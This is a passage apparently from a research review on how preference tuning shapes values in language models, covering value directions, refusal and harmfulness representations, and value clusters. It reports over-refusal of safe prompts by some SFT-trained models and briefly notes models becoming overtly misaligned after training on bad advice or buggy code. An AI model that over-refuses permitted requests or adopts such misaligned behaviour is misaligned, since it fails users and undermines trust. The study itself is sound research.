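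SFT data have no rejected answers, so for those data the researchers subtracted the answer the model would have given anyway. A positive prediction means little by itself, because value directions may share a generic part that aligns with almost any dataset. The researchers therefore compared the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the actual changes. If the generic part is the same size in every direction, it raises all the predictions by about the same amount and has little effect on their ranking.

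They also tried replacing activations with gradients, which indicate how the activations would have to change to lower the training loss, and with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent each text's meaning. The predictions were better than chance for most of the models. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for SFT. Since the embedding model has no access to Olmo's internals, this result suggests that much of what Olmo will learn from SFT is visible in the text.

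The buggy-code dataset gives the strongest evidence that looking inside the model is useful. The embedding method found only ordinary programming in the data and failed to predict the fall in safety-related values, while the activation method predicted it with moderate success. The model apparently represents the difference between buggy and correct code in a way that overlaps with how it represents the difference between unsafe and safe answers.

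### Whether the predictions go beyond refusal

Sun, Conmy and Engels checked whether their activation method was only detecting a change in refusal. They compared its predictions with a simple benchmark, the correlation between each value's refusal score and its actual change. The method sometimes did better than the benchmark. It could also predict whether values with high refusal scores would rise or fall, which a fixed list of refusal scores can't do.

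They conclude that they were sometimes predicting more than a change in refusal. That seems right, but the extra accuracy doesn't have to come from particular values. Refusal scores are only a rough measure of how cautious a value is, and activations could measure the same single factor more precisely. In one of their own checks, the predictions sometimes improved slightly when they replaced the full value directions with only the leading components. If the predictions had depended heavily on what distinguishes one value from another, removing most of that information should have made them worse.

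The method failed for both of Olmo's SFT stages and for DPO on the harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. In the DPO case, it did not use the model's own answers, which were usually safer than the chosen ones. It does use them for SFT, but heavy training may change a model so much that its old answers are no longer a useful comparison.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers only changes the sign of each prediction, so the method always predicts that training on reversed labels will produce exactly opposite changes. In the retraining experiment described earlier, the two models did not mirror each other. The method also ranks changes without estimating their size, and it did not predict that the Llama models trained on bad advice would become overtly misaligned. The researchers describe their results overall as somewhat inconclusive.

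A random 1% of a dataset gave similar and stable predictions, which the researchers take to mean that the signal is spread thinly through the data. In Olmo 3's DPO data, 1% is about 2,600 pairs, so a value at stake in one pair in a thousand would come up only two or three times. That is too few for a reliable estimate, so the predictions must depend mainly on differences that recur in many pairs. This fits the broad-trait account, but it would also fit an account in which the model learns several common values.

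The 1% result is about prediction, and no one has shown that training on 1% of the pairs has the same effect as training on all of them. An average can also hide what a model learns from a small part of the data, such as the few pairs that account for much of OLMo 2's triggered compliance.

### Predicting transfer between values

Liu and colleagues tested whether the similarity between two value directions predicts how far training on one value changes the other. They compared five ways of representing a value, checking the predictions from each against the transfer matrix described earlier. One used only the value's written description, and another used text embeddings of answers that favour or oppose the value. The other three used the model's activations, its gradients, or the changes in its weights after a short fine-tuning run.

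The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the matrix, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions. Descriptions predict the matrix poorly because values that sound different can favour similar answers. For example, avoiding a preachy tone and respecting a user's risky choices are worded differently, but both favour helping without a lecture. The text-embedding model's predictions improved substantially when it was given examples of behaviour instead of descriptions, so part of the activation-based methods' advantage comes from having examples rather than from looking inside the model.

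No method of this kind could reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer may not be. For example, training on honesty may change tact more than training on tact changes honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at about 0.89 by averaging each transfer score with its counterpart in the other direction and correlating the averages with the original scores. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, and 0.89 to about four-fifths, so most of what a symmetric measure could predict remains unexplained.

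The result also doesn't show that many separate values are involved. If every value were just a position on one scale from cautious to permissive, values on the same side would have similar directions and rise together in training, while values on opposite sides would have opposed directions and move apart. Similarity would then predict transfer even if there were only one tendency. Predicting the matrix again from the leading component alone, as Sun, Conmy and Engels did for their own predictions, would show how much the other components improve the prediction.

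Another comparison helps test whether the side effects in the transfer experiment arose mostly because pairs chosen for one value also taught others. If so, directions computed from the actual DPO pairs should predict transfer much better than directions computed from generic examples. They did only slightly better with the activation method, by an amount that could be chance, and clearly worse with gradients. This somewhat supports the idea that values are linked inside the model. But Liu and colleagues suggest that the generic examples also have a sharper contrast between answers that favour a value and answers that oppose it, which could hide an advantage of the real pairs.

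Similar directions seem to matter for how well a model returns to its trained values, as well as for transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated the set into the conversation. The model returned to its trained values better when the directions in a set were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with how similar the values' descriptions were was only 0.12, which could be chance. Values with similar directions may reinforce each other, but this would be true whether they belong to one broad tendency or to a smaller group.

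### One axis or four groups

For each model, Liu and colleagues made a table of how similar every pair of values is. They then compared the tables, because different models' activations are organised differently and their directions can't be compared number by number. Across the eight combinations of base model and training method, the average rank correlation between tables was 0.84. Some of this agreement may arise because the models had the same instructions for writing their examples and the same outside model filtered the results. The correlation is still high for models from two families and of very different sizes.

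They then grouped 266 values by the similarity of their directions in Olmo 3.1 32B after SFT. The four groups were:

- attunement, which covers healthy relationships and the user's emotional growth
- rigour, which covers careful reasoning, objectivity and doing a task well
- stewardship, which covers the long-term good of society and the interests of third parties
- integrity, which covers professional norms, intellectual honesty and truth-seeking

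The researchers set the number of groups to four, and the algorithm would have returned three or six if they had chosen those numbers instead. The groups also help predict the effects of training, which is a better sign that they are meaningful. Liu and colleagues sorted the 49 trained values into the four groups and checked whether values in the same group had similar side effects. The grouping scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings of the same sizes. An older taxonomy based on written descriptions scored 0.95, and one based on theories of human values scored 1.62.

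But a single tendency could also produce a score above chance. If training sets differed only in how much more or less cautious they made a model, those that increased caution would have the opposite side effects to those that reduced it. Any grouping that roughly separated the two kinds would then beat a random one, even if it had four groups. Repeating the test after subtracting the best single factor from the transfer matrix would settle whether a single tendency explains the score.

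The boundaries between groups also vary between models. When Liu and colleagues repeated the grouping with Qwen3 8B, the two models' underlying similarity tables correlated at 0.82, but their groupings agreed at only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This would be expected if values are spread fairly continuously, because the algorithm must still draw boundaries somewhere, and a small difference between models can move a value across one.

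The two studies conflict less than their different emphases suggest. Their lists of values come from the same survey of Claude's conversations and are nearly identical, with 265 values in one and 266 in the other. Principal component analysis finds the main axes along which points vary, while clustering sorts the points into groups. The attunement cluster could easily lie at the emotional end of the second axis and the rigour cluster at the logical end, with stewardship and integrity towards the safe end of the first. Anyone with both sets of directions could check this, but nobody has published the comparison.

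If the two pictures match, models represent values with a few broad dimensions, of which caution is one. That is more dimensions than the strictest broad-trait account allows, but fewer than we would expect if each value were largely independent, as in a specific-value account. The evidence for the shared factor is more direct in one respect, because Sun, Conmy and Engels used the DPO data and SFT checkpoint of a real chat model. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on whether directions matter in training, because they trained on 49 values separately and used examples that did not come from the test.

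### Harmfulness and refusal

The safe–non-safe component could represent a readiness to refuse, a judgement about what is harmful, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers evidence that chat models represent these separately. The study examined two Llama models and one Qwen model, concentrating on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer, they mostly grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

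The researchers tested cause and effect using harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction left it at no, so the two directions have different effects. The second result is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because a refusal might also begin with a word like "no".

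Harmfulness directions varied more with the type of risk than refusal directions did. A model may therefore recognise different kinds of harm in different ways but refuse in a more uniform way. If preference tuning weakened this shared refusal response, the model would refuse fewer requests of many unrelated kinds, as the broad-trait account predicts, and its judgements of harm could stay intact. Consistent with this, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed how they represented harmfulness. However, that training was far more one-sided than ordinary preference data, and a judgement of harm is only one of the many things these studies count as values.

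### How training changes the representation of refusal

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the base version of an OLMo model has no working refusal direction, that one is present after SFT, and that DPO largely preserves it. So DPO may do more to change when and how strongly the model uses an existing response than to create a new one. However, released checkpoints differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one stage.

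In a more controlled comparison, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models to refuse harmful requests by ordinary SFT, by SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and by ORPO, a preference method that combines imitating the chosen answer with comparing it to the rejected one. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different direction. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Adding a comparison between answers thus changed the representation of refusal less than adding reasoning did.

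The SFT and ORPO versions of Llama behaved differently despite having similar directions. The SFT version gave harmful answers to 34.3% of the requests in one test, compared with 1.2% for the ORPO version, yet it also refused more of XSTest's safe prompts (59.6% against 34.4%). A single tendency to refuse can't describe this difference, because the ORPO version was better at refusing harmful requests and less prone to refuse harmless ones. However, the two versions were trained on somewhat different data, because ORPO needs pairs and Nguyen and colleagues had to assemble a different set of prompts for it.

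These results may not carry over to DPO. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data with six different objectives. They found that, with enough training, DPO shifted the models' measured personality traits, while ORPO had no significant effect.

### Why a shared direction doesn't prove a shared lesson

A value direction describes how a model represents a set of answers. Similar directions are not enough to conclude that preference tuning taught the model a general trait, because directions can be alike for at least three other reasons.

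The example answers for different values may be alike. The directions for values with high refusal scores will all point from complying towards declining, even if the model represents the values themselves quite differently. Leaving out refusals removes the most obvious overlap, but cautious answers may also share a gentle tone, extra warnings or a suggestion to ask a professional.

The similarity may also date from pretraining. People who are careful about one thing are often careful about others, and a model that learns to predict their writing could represent those values together. Liu and colleagues found that activations from base models predicted transfer in their SFT runs better on average than activations from models that had been through neutral SFT. The links between values were therefore largely in place before any SFT. Nguyen and colleagues likewise suspect that concepts of harm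 come from pretraining, because even the earliest layers affected refusal in nearly all of their models. An existing link makes it easier for a change in one value to spread to others, but it doesn't show that a particular dataset caused the change.

Finally, the test can make prediction and outcome agree even when no value has changed. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses the same example answers to derive the value directions and to define the scale on which the judge scores the model. If the cautious examples share an irrelevant feature, such as length, the method will predict that a dataset favouring long answers strengthens all the cautious values. The trained model's longer answers may then match the cautious examples better. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate examples, but their scores still come from conflicts between values, where a gain for one is usually a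 loss for another.

An intervention during training would be more convincing than any comparison of directions. Researchers could repeat DPO from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint while preventing changes along the safe–non-safe component, and run a control that blocks a random direction of the same size. If the values then stayed the same, the shared component would be responsible for the change that DPO normally produces. If they changed almost as much as before, preference tuning would have to be changing them in another way. As in Nadaf's similar experiment on emergent misalignment, the blocking might also stop the model from learning its task, so researchers would need to check that it still learnt to prefer the chosen answers.
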